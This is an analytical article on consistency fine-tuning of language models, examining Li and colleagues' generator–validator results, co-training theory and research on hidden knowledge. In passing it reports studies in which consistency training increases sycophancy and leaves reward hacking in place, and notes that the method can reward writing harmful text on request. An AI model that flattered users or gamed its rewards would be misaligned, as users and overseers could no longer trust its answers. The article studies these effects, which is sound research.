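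| Task | Before | Self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 62.6 | 82.6 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Plan arithmetic | 71.2 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 49.0 | 44.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 74.8 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Style transfer | 75.9 | 73.6 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 | 53.5 | 79.7 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
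| Average | 65.1 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 93.0 | 94.1 |

The first round added 20.8 points on average, the second 7.1 and the third 1.1. (The paper's text gives 16% for the first round, which doesn't match its table.) Self-training slightly lowered the average, so practising on the prompts alone can't account for the gains.

The paper's abstract reports a rise "from 60% to 93%", but about 5 of those 33 points did not come from training. The 60% is Alpaca's 59.9% from the June 2023 comparison. Before training, the researchers changed the prompts for the two arithmetic tasks to use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This raised arithmetic from 53.9% to 62.9% and plan arithmetic from 50.2% to 71.2%. Together with a small unexplained difference in style transfer, these gains brought the average to 65.1% before any fine-tuning. From that baseline,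 two rounds of training added 27.9 points and three rounds added 29.0, which is still a large improvement.

Chain-of-thought prompting also changes what the arithmetic test measures. In the new validator prompt, the model first works out the answer and then compares it with the proposed one. To judge whether 50 − 2903 is −2853, it writes the subtraction and its result, notes that the result matches the proposed answer, and answers "True". The validator is now in effect a second generator with a comparison at the end, so part of the consistency score reflects whether two attempts at the same calculation agree.

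The biggest gain, 49 points, came in prompt prioritisation. The intended response to a conflicting prompt is to refuse in character, which also makes the persona obvious to the validator, as GPT-3.5's refusals did. So in this task, the filter would be more likely to keep the intended responses than texts that drop the persona.

That isn't true of harmful questions, where consistency also stayed lowest. When the prompt asks for a harmful reply, the filter keeps the pair if the validator labels the reply harmful. The training data can therefore include harmful text written on request, and a model can raise its score by getting better at writing it. A model that refused both kinds of request in the same words would stay near 50%.

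### Labelling the pairs instead of discarding them

Discarding every inconsistent pair seems wasteful, particularly in the first round, when about a third of all pairs are inconsistent. Li and colleagues tried keeping every pair and marking it with its consistency label, c. The model trains on sequences that begin with this label, and after training, every prompt begins with the label for "consistent".

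Fine-tuning without the filter raised average consistency to 69.1%, compared with 85.9% after one round of filtering. Consistency was 53.0% on prompt prioritisation, compared with 87.0% with the filter, and 54.3% on harmful questions, compared with 79.7%.

In principle, the two methods should give the same result, because the examples marked "consistent" are exactly those that the filter keeps. A model that learned the labelled data perfectly would behave like the filtered model whenever it saw that mark. The gap must therefore come from how the network learns, not from what the data contains. The researchers suggest that the labelled model uses some of its capacity to imitate inconsistent pairs, which the filtered model never sees, though they say the exact reason is unknown. A few passes of fine-tuning may also not be enough to make a single mark at the start of a prompt control everything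 that follows.

### New styles, questions and topics

If the model had only memorised verdicts on particular examples during training, its consistency shouldn't carry over to new ones. Li and colleagues tested this in three ways, with these results in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Before | Self-training | Consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 71.4 | 68.3 | 86.1 |
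| 40 writing styles | 12 other styles | 65.9 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Harmful questions on 5 topics | Harmful questions on 5 other topics | 75.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 |

Consistency rose by 14.7, 21.2 and 14.6 points, so the model had learned something more general than its training examples. It is less clear how general, because many of the new styles, which the researchers describe as unseen tasks, closely resemble the training styles. For instance, the model trained on "witty", "playful" and "inspirational", and the test included "humorous", "lighthearted" and "motivational". The paper's text also gives "exaggerated" as an example of an unseen style, although it appears in the list of training styles.

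For the harmful questions, training covered race, society, stereotypes, legal matters and toxicity, while the test covered the economy, the environment, ethics, and physical and psychological harm. Alpaca scored 75.3% on these test topics before training, against 51.6% in the main experiment, so the topics must have been much easier or the test must have differed in some other way. The 89.9% after training therefore isn't comparable with the 82.8% in the main results.

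All three tests also keep the form of the task the same. A model that learned to prefer its own rewrite, or the answer it would label as correct, could do the same with new styles and new trivia. Training on one task and testing on another, such as training on arithmetic and testing on trivia, would show whether the model had learned to be consistent in general, but none of the experiments does this.

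### Smaller models

The same method raised consistency in smaller versions of Alpaca on every task that the researchers tried, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Arithmetic | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| 7B | Plan arithmetic | 52.9 | 77.9 |
| 7B | Style transfer | 60.7 | 82.2 |
| 7B | Harmful questions | 58.1 | 71.2 |
| 7B | Question answering | 68.5 | 75.6 |
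| 7B | Prompt prioritisation | 58.3 | 64.8 |
| 13B | Prompt prioritisation | 45.7 | 70.1 |

On prompt prioritisation, larger models gained more. The 7B model gained 6.5 points, the 13B model 24.4, and the 30B model 38 in its first round alone. On style transfer, however, the 7B model gained 21.5 points and the 30B model 18.0 over three rounds.

The 36-point gain on arithmetic is the most revealing because the 7B model began at chance. As in the example of the validator that favors neither answer, agreement can grow from almost nothing. However, consistency fine-tuning sometimes failed to improve accuracy in the smaller models. In the October 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues suggest that the 7B model was too inaccurate at the start, so even the pairs that agreed were of poor quality.

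### When the form of the verdict changes

The method did much worse on question answering when the model had to judge a single answer true or false instead of choosing between two answers. Training raised Alpaca-30B's consistency from 51.3% to 54.5% in the true-or-false version, and from 79.9% to 96.4% in the original two-answer version.

Li and colleagues say the two designs show similar trends. That is fair for the validator's accuracy, which rose by about 4 points in both, but not for consistency, which rose by 3.2 points in one and 16.5 in the other.

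Before training, the validator was almost equally accurate in the two formats on test answers that didn't come from Alpaca, at 66.1% for true-or-false and 65.4% for two options, so it wasn't simply worse at true-or-false questions. A likelier explanation is that choosing between two of the model's own answers is an easy test of agreement. The generator has already labelled one answer as correct, and the validator only has to choose the same one. In the true-or-false format, the validator has to accept that answer and reject the other without seeing them side by side. A model that rates both answers as plausible can pass the two-option test every time and still accept both when it judges them separately.

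## Whether the pairs that agree are the pairs that are right

Consistency fine-tuning is supposed to work without an answer key because, as Li and colleagues argue, pairs that agree are more likely to be correct. They could check this on arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. Keeping only the pairs that agree made the answers in Alpaca-30B's training data much more accurate. For Alpaca-7B, it improved the validator's verdicts but barely improved the generator's answers.

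### What the filter selects

When the prompt asks for a right answer, the filter keeps the pair if the validator accepts that answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a surviving answer is right are

odds(right | kept) = odds(right) × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong).

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The fraction at the end is the rate at which the validator accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If this fraction is 1, the filter discards right and wrong answers at the same rate and the data gets no better, and if it is below 1, the data gets worse.

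Filtering raised the share of right answers from 66% to 83% for Alpaca-30B on arithmetic. The odds of a right answer rose from 1.9 to 4.9, so the validator accepted right answers about 2.5 times as often as wrong ones. For Alpaca-7B, the share rose only from 39.3% to 42.7%, so the validator accepted right answers about 1.15 times as often. Li and colleagues don't report these ratios, which are calculated here from their percentages.

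| Model and role | Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Ratio | Test accuracy before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B generator | 66% | 83% | 2.5 | 66.8% → 71.5% |
| 30B validator | 72% | 91% | 3.9 | 74.3% → 86.9% |
| 7B generator | 39.3% | 42.7% | 1.15 | 39.3% → 36.9% |
| 7B validator | 40.1% | 57.6% | 2.0 | 53.9% → 62.3% |

The 30B test results are from the first round of training. In both models, the role whose data improved more also gained more accuracy. The 7B generator, whose training data was still mostly wrong after filtering, got slightly worse. The 7B validator would have needed a ratio above 1.54 for right answers to make up half of the filtered data.

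Question answering shows a similar pattern. Filtering raised the 30B generator's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, only from 0.39 to 0.41, and training barely changed the generator's accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that a role improves when filtering makes its data much more accurate. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two tasks.

The validator's data looks more accurate than the generator's partly because it includes numbers that the model deliberately made up as wrong answers, which are easier to judge. When the validator accepts an answer that the generator wrote as right, the verdict is correct only if the answer is. The 30B validator was therefore correct on only 83% of those surviving pairs. If there were equally many surviving pairs of each kind, it must have been correct on about 99% of those with deliberately wrong answers to reach 91%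 overall.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's overall accuracy. By this measure, the arithmetic filter had a gain of 17 points for the 30B model and 3.4 for the 7B model. Across the paper's 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from a different family checked them. More accurate models didn't benefit more from checking themselves, because they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

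The filter may help less with newer models. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that a second check adds little when a model has already checked its work while answering.

### Co-training and independent errors

Li and colleagues compare their method to co-training, which has a mathematical theory of when two classifiers can improve by training on each other's labels. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), Blum and Mitchell used co-training to find course home pages among 1,051 university web pages, starting from 12 labelled examples. One classifier used the words on the page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. In each round, each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about, and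 both then trained on the enlarged set. The page classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the link classifier's fell from 12.4% to 11.6%. Combining the two classifiers gave an error rate of 5.0%.

Blum and Mitchell's proof assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the label, and that the two views are independent given the label. For example, once we know that a page is a course page, the words in the links to it don't help us predict the words on the page. The link classifier's mistakes then act like random noise in the page classifier's training data, which averages out over enough examples. If the mistakes depended on the page's wording, the page classifier would learn them as if they were a real pattern. Blum and Mitchell doubted that real web pages satisfy the independence assumption.

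Under the same independence assumption, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that if two classifiers rarely disagree on unlabelled data, both must have low error rates, provided someone can tell which label is which. That still takes a few labelled examples, because two classifiers that always swapped "right" and "wrong" would agree just as often. Dasgupta and colleagues say the independence assumption is only approximately true in practice.

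Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe later proofs that need weaker conditions. Even under these conditions, one classifier can improve another only if it gets some examples right that the other gets wrong. If the classifiers never disagree, co-training becomes ordinary self-training. Wang and Zhou also prove that the classifiers stop improving after some number of rounds, and note that classifiers that start out too weak can make each other worse. Both results resemble what happened to Alpaca, although the proofs don't cover language models.

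A generator and a validator that share one network and see the same question are unlikely to make independent errors. If a model makes a borrowing error when it subtracts, it may make the same error when it checks the subtraction. The risk is higher with the chain-of-thought validator used for arithmetic, which redoes the calculation.

More recent experiments have measured how often models make the same errors as generators and as validators. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six vision-language models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without showing which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each validator was and how convincing each generator's errors were. When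 the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched the old ones or were compatible with them.

A model is less likely to repeat another model's mistakes than its own. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. But another model isn't always the better judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught its own errors more easily than those of the stronger models.

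*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested whether agreement with other models produces better training data. The researchers sampled several solutions to each maths problem and trained on those that matched a target answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 1.5 points when the target was the model's own most common answer, 4.5 points when it was the consensus of other models, and 5.5 points when it was the correct answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, its own most common answer worked about as well as the consensus of other models. The gains on three benchmarks were 9.0, 3.7 and 3.3 points with its own answer, and 8.5, 5.7 and 2.7 with the consensus. A model's agreement with itself can therefore be a useful signal even when its errors aren't independent.

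### Accuracy over three rounds

The table shows Alpaca-30B's scores before training and after rounds 1, 2 and 3, in percent. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Generator | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8 → 71.5 → 71.7 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 86.9 → 85.4 → 82.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 44.1 → 63.1 → 62.5 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.5 → 95.2 → 96.3 |
| Prompt prioritisation | 41.8 → 77.7 → 85.5 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 91.6 → 99.6 → 99.6 |
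| Question answering | 66.3 → 67.1 → 67.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.1 → 67.8 → 69.6 |
| Style transfer | 89.2 → 92.2 → 90.6 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 82.7 → 85.1 → 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 75.4 → 86.6 → 87.3 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.2 → 96.4 → 96.7 |
| Average | 63.9 → 76.4 → 77.5 → 73.9 | 79.9 → 87.2 → 88.3 → 88.4 |

The generator averages are rough because GPT-4 graded the generator on prompt prioritisation, style transfer and harmful questions, while the other three tasks were graded against exact answers.

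In the first round, the generator's accuracy improved by 12.4 points on average and the validator's by 7.2, while unfiltered self-training improved them by only 0.2 and 1.2. Almost half of the generator's gain came from one task, prompt prioritisation, and another quarter came from plan arithmetic.

The next two rounds raised consistency more than accuracy. From round 1 to round 3, average consistency rose by 8.2 points and the validator's accuracy by 1.2, while the generator's score fell by 2.5. That fall came entirely from plan arithmetic, and the generator's average on the other five tasks rose by 0.2 points. In ordinary arithmetic, consistency rose from 82.6% to 96.5% over the same rounds, but the validator's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 82.9%.

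The paper's summary of these results is confusing. The main text reports average gains of 14% for the generator and 8.5% for the validator. The 14% fits the generator's 13.6-point gain at round 2, but the 8.5% fits round 3, when the generator's gain had fallen to 10.0 points. The abstract gives 16% and 6.3%, which don't match any single round.

An appendix table of arithmetic results also seems to have its labels swapped. It lists 82.9% as the generator's accuracy and 72.7% as the validator's, the reverse of the main results. It gives the untrained validator's accuracy as 17.5%. If the labels are swapped, the untrained generator's 66.8% would fit there instead. The 17.5 may be a copying error, since the neighbouring table gives the same number as the improvement in the 7B validator's data.

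### How many wrong answers the trained validator accepts

The published figures set a lower limit on how many of its own wrong arithmetic answers the model accepted after round 3. Suppose half of 200 test items ask for a right answer. At 72.7% accuracy, about 27 of those 100 answers are wrong. At 96.5% consistency, the generator and validator disagree on 7 of the 200 items. Even if all 7 disagreements are about those wrong answers, the validator accepts at least about 20 of them.

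Even if the validator rejected one of these wrong answers in each of the 7 disagreements, it would still accept the other 20, or about three quarters. If the disagreements were split evenly between requests for right and wrong answers, it would accept at least 87% of them. This calculation, which the paper doesn't make, assumes that the consistency and accuracy figures come from the same or similar items.

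In the first-round data, the untrained validator accepted right answers about 2.5 times as often as wrong ones. Even if it accepted every right answer, then, it accepted only about 40% of the generator's wrong ones. After three rounds of training, it accepted most of the wrong answers.

A perfect validator would have had a consistency score below 96.5%. When the generator was asked for right answers, 72.7% of its answers were right, and a perfect validator would have accepted only those. It would also have rejected all the answers that were wrong by request, for a score of at most (72.7 + 100)/2 = 86.4%. The same ceiling applies to any validator whose verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. To reach 96.5%, the validator has to accept wrong answers more often when the generator was asked for a right answer than when it was asked for a wrong one.

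This is compatible with the validator's 82.9% accuracy on the test. For the arithmetic test, Li and colleagues prompted another model, text-davinci-003, to write the incorrect answers. A validator can be good at rejecting those and still accept the mistakes its own generator makes when prompted for a correct answer.

Filtering also becomes less useful as the validator accepts more mistakes. In the example, at most 73 of the roughly 93 answers that pass the filter would be right, so a fourth round would train on data that is at most 78% correct, compared with 83% in the first round.

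### A validator that may check too little

Plan arithmetic may have another problem. The generator is supposed to change exactly one number, but the validator can't check this because its prompt doesn't include the original equation.

For example, a generator asked to change 4×19 + 3×11 so that the result is 52 could write 4×10 + 3×4 = 52. The calculation is correct, so the validator should accept it, and the filter would keep the pair. But the answer breaks the generator's instructions because it changes both 19 and 11.

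The round 3 scores fit this explanation. Consistency was 97.0%, so the validator must have accepted at least 94% of the answers written to hit the target, although only 47.5% of the generator's answers were right. Yet the validator was 96.3% accurate at checking calculations on the test. If it was about as accurate on the model's own answers, many of the answers marked wrong must have hit the target but broken the one-number rule.

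The paper doesn't say what kinds of errors the generator made, or whether the accuracy score enforces the one-number rule. The validator might instead have accepted wrong sums written by its own generator, as it seems to have done in ordinary arithmetic. Counting the changed numbers in the model's answers would show whether the generator learned to change several. If it did, a validator prompt that includes the original equation could stop the filter from rewarding those answers.

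### The authors' reply

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent while both roles are wrong, but they respond that accuracy rose in practice. After the first round, 11 of the 12 generator and validator scores were higher than before training, and the other, the validator's score on plan arithmetic, fell by half a point. Agreement between the two roles wouldn't produce these gains by itself.

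They also argue that when one role is much stronger, mainly the weaker one improves. On question answering and style transfer, the 30B validator gained 4.2 and 9.9 points over three rounds, while the generator did no better than with self-training. A gain in only one role can still be a real improvement, since the validator is scored against correct labels in these tests.

For the smaller models, the average of generator and validator accuracy rose on every task the paper reports in that comparison, but this average can hide a serious loss in one of the two. On question answering, Alpaca-7B's validator improved from 59.8% to 75.3%, while its generator's score fell from 62.6 to 50.4. The average rose by 1.6 points, but someone who only reads the model's answers would get worse answers.

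Li and colleagues found that in many tasks, later rounds of fine-tuning made the model more consistent but somewhat less often correct. They recommend plotting both consistency and correctness and choosing the balance that suits the intended use. This is sensible advice, but knowing when to stop requires an answer key, at least for a test set.

Later experiments that trained models on their own most common answer have had mixed results. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained this way to read charts. On chart types left out of the training, accuracy fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points. Where the majority answer was wrong before training, notably on scatter plots, the model gave it more consistently afterward.

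In contrast, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a different training method, which also uses the model's agreement with itself, raised scores by up to 12 points on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. So agreement can help or hurt, and the agreement score alone doesn't show which.

### Tests that would tell knowledge from matched behaviour

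The most direct test would track each item on which the model contradicted itself before training and use an answer key to check how training resolved the contradiction.

| Before training | After training | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, rejected | Right answer, accepted | The validator improved |
| Wrong answer, rejected | Right answer, accepted | The generator improved |
| Wrong answer, rejected | Wrong answer, accepted | The validator now misses the error |
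| Right answer, rejected | Wrong answer, accepted | The generator got worse, and the validator is still wrong |

In arithmetic, the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 37.1% before training to 3.5% after three rounds. The published averages don't show how many of the initially inconsistent pairs ended up in each row of this table. Researchers would also need several samples per question, because a pair can move between rows by chance even if the model hasn't changed.

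Overall scores can hide answers that are consistent but wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured both accuracy and consistency for each item in four sets of financial questions, where consistency was how often the answer stayed the same across variations of the question. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of 0.8 or higher, and most of these were identical in every variation.

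A second test would have the trained validator judge answers that the generator wrote before training, and the original validator judge answers from the trained generator, to show which role had changed. The answers should include real mistakes from both this model and another model. If the trained validator rejects the other model's mistakes but accepts more of this model's mistakes than before, it has learned to match the generator, even if its overall test accuracy has risen.

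Control groups can show what the agreement filter contributes. Li and colleagues compared training on the filtered pairs with self-training on all pairs. It would also be useful to test a filter that discards the same number of pairs at random, to control for the amount of data, and one that keeps only correct pairs, to show how much a perfect filter could achieve.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows why the unfiltered control matters. It compared several consistency methods with simple self-training on models with known faults. Both had similar effects on most faults, including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. So selecting consistent answers wasn't the main reason for those changes. But self-training had almost no effect on sycophancy (−0.7 points), while the consistency methods increased it by an average of 4.1 points.

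Researchers can also check whether training lets the generator solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Consensus as Privileged Context*, the trained model solved some problems that it had never solved in 32 attempts before training. This is evidence against the idea that training only makes a model repeat its usual answers. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time would still fail 32 times in a row about 72% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of those problems. Hundreds of attempts before training would make the comparison more reliable.

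## 2024–2025: Whether a wrong verdict shows missing knowledge

A model that gets a question wrong 32 times in a row may still have the right answer in its weights. A wrong verdict is also weak evidence of missing knowledge. For example, ChatGPT rejected 7+8=15 although it could add the two numbers. How much consistency training can help depends on why the model went wrong, and there are three main possibilities.

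| Knowledge is | Meaning | What consistency training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing in the weights favours the right answer over plausible wrong ones | Align two guesses |
| Masked | The weights hold the fact, but the form of the question is too demanding | Make the model better at that form of question |
| Unexpressed | The weights hold the fact, but the model rarely or never writes it | Make the right answer likelier, if it gets into the training data |

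Suppose a model has no information about who wrote an obscure novel. It writes each of ten names equally often and accepts each of them half the time. After a few rounds of filtering and training, it may settle on one name and accept it every time, but that name still has a one in ten chance of being right. The training has also removed the variation in the model's answers, which was a warning sign.

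Proving that a model lacks a fact is hard, because the model can fail any given test for the other two reasons. Some later experiments avoid this problem by teaching models invented facts.

### Questions that are too demanding

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed the psychologists' term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. They expected these demands to hurt small models more than large ones.

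The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and made two comparisons. In the first, the model either wrote an answer or "chose" one, meaning the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers. The tasks were to continue a pattern in a grid of digits and to solve trick problems. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat seems to cost $3, but it actually costs $1.50.

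The second comparison is closer to the difference between a validator's verdict and a generator's probabilities. For grammar, one method showed the model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and asked which was more correct. The other checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Hu and Frank also compared reading the model's next-word probabilities directly with prompting it to predict the next word.

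The easier method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. For tasks scored by accuracy, Hu and Frank measured this advantage in log-odds. For example, if a model scores 80% with the easier method and 60% with the harder one, the gap is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The link between model size and the gap was statistically significant for three of the four tasks, but not for the trick problems. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten checkpoints during its training. The easier method revealed the model's abilities earlier.

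The first comparison is weak evidence of masked knowledge. A model that guesses will get some multiple-choice items right but will hardly ever write the correct digits, so there would be a gap even if the model had no ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because chance is 50% with either method. But its result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to chance when prompted, whatever their size. Each task also had only one prompt wording, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

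A validator prompt is easier in that the model only has to choose between two words, but harder in that it has to process a question about an answer. These experiments therefore don't show whether the model will do better overall as a generator or as a validator.

### Verdicts as a second opinion

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, comparing their prompted judgements of sentences with the probabilities they assigned to them. On 1,048 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, every model beat chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested through their probabilities, while larger ones did better when prompted. The format of a question can therefore hide what a small model knows, though a large model's verdict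 may be a better guide to its knowledge than its probabilities are.

Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-30B both fall below this size threshold, so some of the validator's improvement after consistency fine-tuning may have come from practice with the format. That would fit the arithmetic results for Alpaca-7B, whose validator improved by 8.4 points while its generator got slightly worse. Superficial clues could produce the same pattern, however. A useful control would train the validator on correct verdicts about unrelated facts. If its verdicts on the original facts then improved, the model must already have had some of the information.

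Although both methods were accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 85% of pairs, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs with unrelated errors, and on about 81% with a kappa of 0.25. At that kappa, about 93% of the answers they agreed on would be right.

In this invented example, agreement is a good filter because the two methods make mostly different mistakes. But linguists wrote the sentences, so the result doesn't show that a validator would catch its own generator's errors equally well.

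Song and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's prompted judgements reflect special access to its own probabilities. Similar models make similar judgements, so a model's judgements could match its own probabilities better than they match an unrelated model's even without such access. They therefore included near-copies, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. If a model could introspect, its judgements should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-copy.

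Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Once they adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities slightly less well than they matched the probabilities of models from other families. They then repeated the test with 4,000 word-prediction items. Half of these were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so the two methods couldn't match merely because both were right. Again, models had no special access to their own probabilities.

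*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion. Models fine-tuned to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, predicted them better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the experiment didn't control for how similar the models were, but accept that their own null result might not hold for larger, closed models. *Looking Inward* itself reports that models failed to predict some properties of longer answers and had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy.

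If a validator's verdict doesn't reflect the generator's probabilities, a wrong verdict is weak evidence of what the generator would write. This partly helps consistency training, because the generator and validator can correct each other only if they make different mistakes.

### Right answers that never appear

The strongest evidence for unexpressed knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

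K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

This is close to AUROC calculated within a single question. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one. By this definition, a model has perfect knowledge of the fact if K is 1.

K depends on the score used for ranking. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Examples are the generator's probability of an answer and the validator's probability of "True", written P(True). An internal score can also use the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

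Their internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 questions, mostly ones the model could already answer. For each of these, the model's most likely answer served as the correct example and a wrong sampled answer as the incorrect one.

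One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's scores show how differently the three methods can rank the same candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Generator probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
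| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The validator would accept both right answers, but also two wrong ones, BMW and BMW Group. Only the probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones. The generator's low score for "Volvo Buses" may be partly due to wording, since a model would probably write the shorter "Volvo" instead.

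The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and used a language model to mark them against the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it to the candidates.

In all 12 combinations of model and subject, P(True) ranked answers better than the generator's probabilities did, and the probe ranked them better than P(True). On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

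In 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In about one in six of these (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. This suggests more than chance, since a random ranking would do as well only if there were five wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples presumably contain many more. In the other five sixths, the model may lack the fact, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

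The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer per question. The models' standard method, taking the most likely token at each step, gave a right answer 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer where it was missing from the samples raised it to 32.0%. Choosing a right answer whenever the original samples contained one would have reached 44.3%, so the models often generated a right answer that the probe didn't rank first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these answers were lucky guesses, in which case neither a right nor a wrong answer proves whether a model knows the fact.

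### Objections to internal scores

A probe learns from an answer key, so its success may overstate what the model itself can use. It can't have memorised the answers to the test questions, since those questions weren't in its training data, but it may combine the numbers in a hidden state in a way that no later step of the network does. The information would then be in the network without influencing what the model writes or accepts.

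Gekhman and colleagues raise another problem with much of the earlier work on probes. A probe that labels single statements as true or false may be detecting uncertainty, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having any idea of the right one. They therefore rank many answers to the same question, which is a harder test. But ranking an answer highest does not show that the model believes it. In the Volvo example, the probe's highest score is 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six candidates, even though the model has perfect knowledge as measured by K.

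The choice of candidates also matters, because the definition compares right answers with every plausible wrong one, while the experiment compared them only with wrong answers the model had written. When the researchers added a reference answer, it was the only candidate the model hadn't produced, and the probe might have favoured it for that reason. The probe's training makes this less likely, because most of its correct examples were answers the model readily gave. Adding wrong names the model had never sampled would settle this, because a probe that detects knowledge should rank them low.

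Whether knowledge counts as hidden also depends on which external scores the researchers try. They used three, with one wording of each question, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without P(True). A better validator prompt might have revealed some of the knowledge that only the probe found. Knowledge that looks unexpressed with one prompt may therefore turn out to be masked with a better one.

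Perfect knowledge is also a fragile measure, since one mislabelled candidate answer can change the result for a question. The experiment didn't test whether models connect an answer to related facts. A model could rank Paris first as the capital of France without connecting this to the fact that Paris is in France. The experiment also covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### The case for training anyway

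Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for self-consistency in general. Because ordinary training scores each output separately, they propose a function, φ, that scores related outputs together. For a generator and a validator, φ could be 0 if the verdict fits the answer and −1 if it doesn't, and developers would train the model to raise its average.

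They assume that models already have much of the required ability. They write that consistency training constrains behaviours models can already produce and doesn't need to teach new ones. This is a reasonable hope if knowledge is masked or unexpressed, but the paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

Pres and colleagues describe filtering and fine-tuning as finding a consistent distribution of outputs close to the model's current one, then moving the model towards it. This does not correct a model whose outputs are already consistent but wrong.

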